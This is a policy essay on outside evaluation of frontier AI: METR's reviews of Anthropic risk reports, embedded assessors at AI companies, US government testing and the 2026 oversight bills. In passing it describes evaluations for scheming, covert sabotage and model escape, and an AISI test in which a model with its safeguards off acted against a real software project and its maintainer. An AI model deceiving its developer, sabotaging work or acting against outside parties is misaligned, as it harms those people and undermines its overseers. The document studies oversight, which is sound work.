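Outside teams examined whether GPT-5 could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments or attack computer systems. OpenAI describes such work as a supplement to the tests it runs under its own rules, the Preparedness Framework. The outside teams therefore helped detect risks, while OpenAI set the standard and decided whether to launch. OpenAI reported their findings in its own documents only "where possible and relevant".

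METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done much of this work and warned people not to conclude too much from it. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

Tests before release also miss what a developer does with a model inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of this internal use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. The developers had to approve any non-public information that METR disclosed, but METR reported that, except where noted, they had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. An evaluator with access to four companies over the same period can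 compare them, which no developer's own safety team can do.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It also sets the thresholds it judges them against. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to update a threshold as it learns more, but anyone comparing two reports has to check whether the model or the threshold has changed.

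METR reviewed part of Anthropic's previous report, from February, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey with coarse questions about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as negative. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

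METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because its own tests had found the model incapable of such work in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of those fields since its release. An authorizer deciding before the launch could not have had the second piece of evidence, which depended on the model already being in use.

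METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public material METR had seen, which included five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published both its original review and one that anticipated the changes. This is a fair example of accountability, because an outsider questioned the company's reasoning and judged it in public, and the company prepared corrections. But METR could not impose any consequence beyond embarrassment.

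In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August report. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

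After reading some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions may have protected real secrets, but intentionally or not, they also made Anthropic's safeguards look better than they were.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote but did neither. In response to Anthropic's feedback, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology, but did not change its conclusions. Even an unused veto can make an author more cautious, and readers cannot see whether it did. The criticism was blunt enough to suggest that the effect here was small.

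### Just under two

METR saw considerably more for two documents it published on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models covered by the report, those of July 15, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately about how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly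 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was consistent with both that estimate and a factor of 1.3, so only someone who had read the private version could tell how close Anthropic thought it was. An outside evaluator can therefore be useful even when a developer has written nothing false.

The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much an evaluator may have to leave out. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

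Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern, because instructions for faster AI research could increase the danger that METR was assessing. Removing the information could also help Anthropic stay ahead of its competitors, and readers cannot tell which motive lay behind a particular redaction.

METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The redactions therefore mattered more than they would have for a simple measurement, because other experts might have reached a different conclusion if they had seen the evidence.

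Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, made a more general version of this argument. The terms "verifying" and "auditing" imply that companies make standardized claims that somebody can check, but companies mostly do not make such claims. No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict is still largely a judgment. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards from judgments whose basis nobody else can examine.

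### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The stated aim was for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace.

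Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasized that Anthropic cannot veto what the independent evaluators publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic's criteria for independence include a requirement that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

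OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-level access on September 12. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described work with four organizations.

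The terms differ a good deal. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce gives its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and company | Team or duration | What the evaluator examines | Announced terms for publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks, with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
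| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | – | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own tests of model behavior such as deception | Findings for the company and the public |
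| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

OpenAI gives its assessors the access it thinks each evaluation needs, which can include source code, training data and conversations with engineers. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run that it and OpenAI agreed on.

Many AI safety researchers told NPR that this fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the program as a voluntary step with credible partners. Narrow access exposes fewer secrets and makes clear what each team must deliver, but a danger may lie in a training run that no outsider was allowed to examine.

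Apollo's assignment partly addresses Cotra's complaint because it covers four specific claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will also list the questions it could not assess. If a model later does harm in one of those areas, OpenAI will find it harder to cite Apollo's report in its defense.

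A rule about conversations with employees is more worrying. Apollo may not publish information from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule can keep a careless remark from becoming an official finding. But at Boeing and Railtrack, people inside the company knew about the danger, and what they knew was not in the papers outsiders received. If an employee told Apollo about such a danger and no document supported the claim, OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

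Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly refused. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Holmstrom and Milgrom advise restricting an evaluator's other paid work, which would favor having one organization help with training and another assess the model publicly.

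### How far the comparison with banks goes

A bank supervisor works for a public authority with legal powers, and the bank cannot remove the supervisor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued a month before the announcement that METR could not do the same job because its access would depend on Anthropic's consent, it had too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought that conflict-of-interest rules like those for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.

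METR's reviews count against the harsher version of this criticism. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably not have published a finding that the company's risk report was inadequate. Gyges's point about revocable access is stronger, because an evaluator can be honest about what it sees and still hesitate to ask for something that might end the arrangement. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a client's power to choose its evaluator affects even people who can do honest work.

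According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that the quality of an evaluation depends on expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. An embedded team's tests are hard to repeat because other evaluators would need similar access. If METR misread Anthropic's private data, for example, probably only Anthropic could correct the mistake.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

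OpenAI announced on October 9, 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

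The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about how to share secrets, and an employee can break it while telling an evaluator something the evaluator ought to know. The public does not have the messages or the policies, so it cannot judge whether the punishment was fair.

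Even if OpenAI acted properly, the dismissals could have reduced the flow of information. An engineer who thinks they might be fired for talking to an evaluator has good reason to say less.

OpenAI's November program includes written protocols for discussions with employees and for settling disputes. Such rules can protect staff by making clear what they may say, but can also discourage them from speaking if anything said outside the approved channel becomes a breach. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the new conditions unacceptable. A legal right to speak to an authorized evaluator, including about trade secrets, would protect employees better than a company's protocol because the company could not withdraw it.

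### The US government as evaluator

The American government's own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a small body within the Commerce Department that assesses models under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April a new director lost the job within days of being hired. A successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has also been acting as the center's director.

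The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It was reportedly ordered to stop, but ABC News establishes only that publication ended. The center could still advise officials privately, but outsiders could no longer compare its findings with the developers' own. The Pentagon's test office has better protection, because the law requires its reports to reach Congress unaltered.

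Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the same report, the commerce secretary had invited both men to co-manage the center six months earlier. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

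Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both are plausible. An evaluator can't do much about a danger if nobody in power listens to it, but officials who want American companies to lead in AI have a reason to dislike bad results. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict between promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. As long as the center publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check whether anyone has changed its findings.

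### The National Security Agency's double role

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 created a separate process for models with advanced hacking abilities. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Mingyan Liu, explains how it works. National security officials develop classified tests and a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models meet the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The government asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

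The NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It also points out that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The NSA does not earn money from model launches, so its conflict of interest differs from a developer's. It might be tempted to cover too many models, because coverage gives the government early access to them. Combining the roles also has a practical justification, since the officials who know most about cyberattacks are probably the best people to design the tests, and publishing the tests could help attackers.

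Outsiders can still check secret tests. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as assessors. They already have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Using the centers would add time and cost, but someone outside the NSA could find its errors without revealing the tests to the public.

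### GPT-5.6 and the September accord

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the closest recent example of a government acting as authorizer. OpenAI first released the model as a limited preview, and it later received clearance for wider release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an outside assessment of GPT-5.6 for strategic deception and sabotage, connected with OpenAI's July 9 system card (the company's published safety report).

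Under a voluntary scheme, clearance is more like advice that a developer chooses to wait for than a license. It can still strongly influence the decision to release, since few companies would want to launch a model against the wishes of a government that may be both a customer and a regulator. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, officials may have real authority without formal authority. But informal power does not have to come with published standards, written reasons or a right of appeal.

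In September, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. President Donald Trump had asked the industry for "tremendous self-policing", and ABC News reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the results. Deadlines followed in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. They are also to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

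All of this remains voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will write the minimum standards themselves, and the auditors may start a month before those standards exist.

The pledge to "hire" an auditor suggests that each company will choose and pay its own, the arrangement that led auditors in Gujarat to file false reports. AI auditors may not behave the same way, since some publish under their own names and have reputations to protect. But the White House published the dates on December 3, which left only four weeks, so companies will probably turn to auditors they already know.

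### When the evaluator's test causes the incident

Evaluators can also create danger. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with the model's safeguards against cyber misuse turned off. During the test, the model acted against a real software project and the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. It described the case that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

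A test of hacking ability needs fairly realistic conditions, or it may miss what the model can do, but realism also gives the model more opportunity to affect people who never agreed to take part. An AI evaluator with faulty containment can therefore cause the harm it is testing for, unlike a pollution auditor, whose faulty instrument does not increase a factory's emissions.

The institute investigated its own test, and Anthropic published an assessment of its own model's conduct, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both deserve credit for publishing, but each was partly examining its own work. Hiriart and colleagues argue that a different body should investigate after an accident, and their argument applies to evaluators as well as developers. An overseer could also approve the containment plan before a risky test and require evaluators to report incidents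 quickly.

Adding more outside evaluators may increase this risk, because each one needs somewhere to run powerful models, sometimes with their safeguards off. Having evaluators work on the developer's premises reduces the number of such places, but it also makes them more dependent on the developer.

### Sorting the episodes

Several of these episodes involve more than one of the problems found in divided public services, and most have another possible explanation.

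| Problem | What happened | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | METR exposed weak evidence in Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic prepared changes | Anthropic had cooperated with the review |
| Accountability | CAISI stopped publishing its findings | The likely weakness was its lack of protection from its superiors, not its separation from developers |
| Fragmentation | The Commerce Department, the NSA and the White House all had a part in federal testing | Nobody has shown that a danger slipped between them |
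| Information loss | Redactions hid most of METR's best evidence from the public | Publishing some of it might have sped up AI development |
| Information loss | Three OpenAI researchers lost their jobs after a dispute involving METR | OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason |
| Blame | The UK institute set the conditions of a test in which Anthropic's model misbehaved | Both may share the blame, and neither need have shifted it |

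The evidence is most direct for information loss, because METR could compare the private and public versions of the same report. The evaluator received much information that the public did not, so an authorizer with access to the private version would have been much better informed than a reader of the public one. Fragmentation and blame shifting are still mostly hypothetical. For instance, OpenAI's four assessors could each assume that another was examining a particular danger, but their work had barely begun.

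The sample is also unrepresentative. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to admit evaluators, and a developer with more to hide would be less likely to. Outsiders learn about these arrangements mainly from announcements, approved reports and disputes, so an evaluation that led a company to fix a model might never become public. Most of the embedded teams had worked for only a few weeks by early December.

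Acting on an evaluation's findings is the least tested step, since none of these episodes clearly shows an evaluator finding a danger before a launch and an authorizer stopping the model because of it. GPT-5.6's limited preview may have given officials time to act on what they found, but the model was cleared after the delay, so the episode does not show whether they would have refused a model that failed.

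METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews described here, but this agreement is hard to interpret because a strict evaluator might have done the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict evaluator would agree with a developer 80 percent of the time and a lenient one 98 percent. The strict evaluator would agree three times in a row about 51 percent of the time and the lenient one about 94 percent, so three agreements would raise the odds that the evaluator was lenient by a factor of less than two. METR's published criticism of Anthropic's evidence is a better sign of its independence, since a lenient evaluator would have had little reason to write it.

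## The proposals of 2026 judged by the evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Several proposals would legally require developers to allow this, and some would also make them wait for a government decision before launching a model.

In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four other House members introduced the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By early December, Trahan had revised it without Obernolte's formal support, three House members had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have circulated their own frameworks, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body.

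### Who would do what

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three congressional texts in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table uses their comparison for the December texts. A dash marks a point that the published account of a design does not settle.

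| Design | Sets the standard | Tests | Pays the evaluator | Sees internal models | Can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Commerce, the developer and the evaluator each set part | Developer, then a licensed private evaluator | Developer hires it | The private evaluator | Commerce secretary, in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act, December | No binding federal safety standard | Private evaluator | – | – | Government |
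| MONITOR Act | – | Private evaluator | – | – | Government, which must approve each release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government | Government evaluators inside the company | – | Government evaluators, before internal use | Commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's draft bill | – | Registered private evaluator | Developer may pay | – | Government, for a few imminent risks |
| OpenAI's framework | – | CAISI before release, plus private assessors | – | – | Not CAISI |
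| Hassabis's proposal | Industry-funded body | – | Industry | – | – |
| EU AI Act | The law, with a code of practice | Developer; the European Commission may also test | Developer, for its own tests | Commission, mainly once a model is on the market | Commission, after release |

The private evaluators in the FRONTIER and MONITOR acts are independent verification organizations, or IVOs, which need a government license. Anthropic's draft would only require evaluators to register. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come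 from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls this much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft a set of sensible policies that the company had promoted since June. Hashim's objection has some merit, because the White House already influences releases without having to meet any such test. However, a written test protects developers from arbitrary decisions, unlike the present arrangement.

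OpenAI's framework would require CAISI to test models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a launch, and that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on how many staff CAISI had.

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these designs in force. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. Developers don't need the European Commission's approval to launch a model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, evaluate it, restrict or recall it, and fine the developer.

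Any law that eventually passes may be weaker than the December drafts. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares American state bills with foreign and voluntary rules. It finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

### How the July FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows in detail how licensed private evaluation could work and where it could go wrong. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes the act as the core of a broader June draft, the Great American AI Act.

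Its strictest rules cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an IVO and give it access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The IVO would examine internal use as well as releases, and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not get a finished report changed before officials saw it.

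The standard is harder to identify. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, but each developer would choose its own risk thresholds. Each IVO would propose its tests and methods, and the department would approve them when it granted the license. The bill also sets an overall requirement that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

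That test could allow a model with a one-in-ten chance of causing a $200 billion disaster if it should otherwise bring $30 billion in benefits, because the average harm is $20 billion. The developer would supply much of the evidence for the estimates of harm and benefit. The bill would give little support to an IVO that wanted to be strict, and two IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either breaking the rules.

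The bill also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The department could raise this threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing, some dangerous models could fall outside the law, including its emergency powers.

Other provisions address problems that evaluators have already faced. An IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access. If federal officials or participating state attorneys general thought the developer had blacked out too much of the public report, they could ask the department to review the redactions within 30 days. METR has no such appeal against Anthropic's redactions. The department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. This resembles the rechecks in Gujarat, but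 the department would not have to do it regularly.

If a model that an IVO had verified later fell short, the department would have to revoke the IVO's license unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception would give evaluators a strong reason to put warnings in writing. It may also encourage them to list every imaginable problem, and officials might then overlook the serious ones.

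The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over a catastrophe unless the victim can show, by clear and convincing evidence, that willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms would accept the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt a small evaluator. But the immunity would also cover carelessness, so a careless IVO would risk little besides its license.

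### Two weeks before an invented launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on March 15. On March 1, an evaluator finds that the model can complete five of the seven steps in a simulated attack on a power company's control system but fails at the sixth. The evaluator thinks ten more days of work would show whether better instructions could get it past that step. The evaluator does not know that an earlier version completed all seven steps once, before further training seemed to remove the ability, but the developer's engineers do.

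Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the released model could carry out the whole attack, and that ten days of testing would have a 70 percent chance of revealing that ability if the model had it. If the tests found nothing, the chance that the model could carry out the attack would fall to about 7 percent. The ten days of testing are worthwhile, but the design determines whether testers get them.

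**A licensed private evaluator combined with government approval** is roughly the MONITOR Act's design, and the July FRONTIER Act supplies procedures that this design could use. The IVO has a right to the earlier version's records, but it has to know they exist and ask for them. It must also decide whether a model's completing five steps out of seven is worth reporting to the government. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A model that fails at the sixth step probably doesn't meet that description.

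The slower procedure in the same bill would not help much. An IVO has seven days to report once it decides that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. If it decided this on March 11, after its ten days of tests, the report would be due on March 18. The developer's reply and the IVO's opinion of it would be due at the department by April 8. Under the FRONTIER Act alone, the model could have been on sale for more than three weeks by then.

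Required approval changes this because the developer cannot launch on March 15 until the government says yes. Delay then costs the developer money, which gives it a reason to answer questions quickly. This holds only if the launch stays blocked for as long as the government has not answered. If Congress set a deadline after which approval became automatic, the developer would release the model with the question unanswered, as it would under OpenAI's framework.

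If the model later helped someone black out a city, the official who signed the approval would have to explain that decision. The official could cite the IVO's report, and the IVO could cite the sentence that mentioned the sixth step. If the developer had concealed the earlier version's success, it would deserve most of the blame, but someone would have to obtain the records to prove it.

The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside the company to test models before internal deployment as well as before release. They might have found the five steps in January, when the company's engineers started using the model. Evaluators working alongside the engineers are also more likely to hear about the earlier version, though an engineer who fears dismissal may still keep quiet.

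The evaluators report within the government, and the commerce secretary can block the release, so the warning is less likely to get lost between organizations. But the secretary might still want to avoid a fight with a large American company over a model that failed the test, in which case the evaluators' own superiors would prefer not to hear more.

Responsibility for a mistake would be clear in one sense, because the government would have set the standard, run the tests and made the decision. But it would then have a strong incentive to defend all three. The British government raised a similar worry when it refused to let its new construction regulator certify products. A body outside the department would therefore need to investigate mistakes. The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

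Suppose **an industry-funded body** charges every large developer a fixed annual fee, writes the standard, assigns the evaluators and makes its certificate voluntary. Its evaluators would depend less on any one developer than an IVO does, so they could report the five steps without fear of losing a contract.

Deciding who receives the report is more awkward. If executives from other developers sit on the board, they learn a rival's launch date and its model's weaknesses, and they gain if the launch is delayed. The developer therefore has good reason to share as little as possible. All the members also benefit from a standard that none of them finds burdensome. The government learns about the sixth step only if the body chooses to tell it.

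The body can withhold its certificate on March 15, but the developer can launch anyway, perhaps describing the certificate as pending. A body like this answers first to its members, and after a disaster each member could say that the standard was a collective decision. Congress could solve most of these problems by requiring the certificate and putting public officials in charge of the board, but the industry would then control little about the body except its funding.

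### Expertise and secrets

The most practical argument against separation is that the people who understand these models best already work for developers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five leading laboratories. *Check Before Launch*, the case for compulsory testing by the think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's annual budget at $15 million, somewhat more than the Associated Press later reported. If five companies each released four major models a year, CAISI could spend an average of at most $750,000 on each model. Any separate evaluator with such a budget would depend on developers for most of what it knew.

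A guaranteed right of access, as in the July FRONTIER Act, is a partial answer, because evaluators have to know what to ask for. At Boeing and at the maker of Grenfell Tower's cladding, the outsiders did not know which result to request. It would be better to require developers to disclose bad results without being asked. In the invented case, the law could require the developer to hand over every test in which any version of the model completed the attack.

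Embedding evaluators in AI companies lets them learn the part of this knowledge that nobody writes down. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published before he introduced the MONITOR Act, Schiff (2026) called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted to require them by law. There is little evidence so far, because the first teams arrived only in the autumn of 2026. As with weapons testers, closeness could also make evaluators less independent, since someone who works alongside the engineers for three years might well come to see the risks as they do.

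Developers could also share their testing tools, meaning the software and practice environments in which a model attempts dangerous tasks. This would save an outside team months of work and let it check whether the developer had run a test properly. But if both use the same practice computer networks, both will miss an attack that those networks don't include. An evaluator should share tools for routine tests, but also pay to develop some of its own and keep those secret.

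Secrecy is a separate and fair objection. Each additional evaluator gives competitors and foreign governments another place to steal a model or learn how to make one more dangerous. The July FRONTIER Act lets developers impose security rules on IVOs if the rules are narrowly designed to protect secrets. It goes further for the annual auditors who check whether developers follow their own frameworks, letting developers limit note-taking and require auditors to read documents on the premises. Those limits protect secrets but make it harder for an auditor to compare two documents or consult a colleague. An authorizer should at least see the unredacted report, and the bill provides for this on request.

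### Who hires the evaluator

Fathom, a group that welcomed the FRONTIER Act, hopes the bill will create a competitive market of independent verifiers. Competition could attract experts a government department could not afford and reward the firms that have the best methods. The firms would compete on different things depending on who their customers were.

If developers choose their own verifiers, each verifier has perhaps five possible customers. One that works for two of them loses half its income if either leaves. Pollution auditors in Gujarat had hundreds of other plants to approach if they lost one, and many still filed false reports. The July FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding, but its section on verification doesn't stop a developer from replacing an IVO whose report it disliked. Anthropic's ban on fees that depend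 on results doesn't prevent this either.

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few laboratories to test, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. Government testers would also not depend on the laboratories as customers. The quality of their work would depend on Congress's willingness to fund it each year.

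Neutral funding could support either public or private evaluators. Suppose five developers each had to pay $20 million a year into a common fund, and the regulator used it to pay evaluators it assigned. The fund would receive $100 million a year, more than six times Third Way's figure for CAISI's budget. A developer just large enough to fall under the July FRONTIER Act's strictest rules spends an average of over $3.3 billion a year on AI, so its payment would be about 0.6 percent of that spending. The bill already includes fees on large developers to cover the cost of registering them, and Congress could extend those fees to testing.

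This is one of the better supported proposals, given the results from Gujarat and the credit-rating agencies, though neither case involved AI. A fund would do nothing about evaluators who hope to work for the developer. That problem calls for a waiting period before staff can move.

### Delay

Much of the harm from a waiting period falls on people who would have benefited from a safe model. The length of the wait depends heavily on staffing. If an evaluator has two teams and each test takes 30 days, three developers that finish models in the same week cannot all get results within a month. Under OpenAI's framework, the third model would be released untested. Under a licensing law, it would wait another month for reasons unrelated to its safety.

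Neither rule is right for every model. A sensible law might let a modest update proceed once the deadline passes but require a decision on a model with a new dangerous capability. Someone would then have to classify each model, and that should not be left to the developer alone.

The laws would also take time to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this the SAFE draft's biggest problem, because the secretary would get emergency powers almost at once but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The July FRONTIER Act could take longer. If it became law on January 1, 2027, the department would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. If the department then licensed the first IVO at the end of September, existing developers would have until September 2028 to hire one, almost 21 months after the law passed. Developers would probably have replaced their current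 models several times by then.

The SAFE draft would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, and require meaningful human oversight of their development. The evidence on divided public services has no equivalent to this part of the draft. The authorizer would act long before a finished model existed to test, so it would depend even more on what the developer told it about work in progress.

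### Political control

Moving the decision from a company to the government replaces one interested party with another. An administration may approve models too readily because it wants American companies to compete, or hold up the models of a company it dislikes. Third Way complains that the White House already "calls the shots" on releases through executive orders and export controls. In August, Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask for its "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models," according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026).

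The July FRONTIER Act gives the emergency power to the commerce secretary alone. The secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security, but does not need the under secretary's agreement, and also appoints the under secretary. Having a single named decision-maker makes it harder for officials to blame each other, as the home secretary and the head of the prison service did after Parkhurst. But it also lets one unwilling politician stop the whole system from acting.

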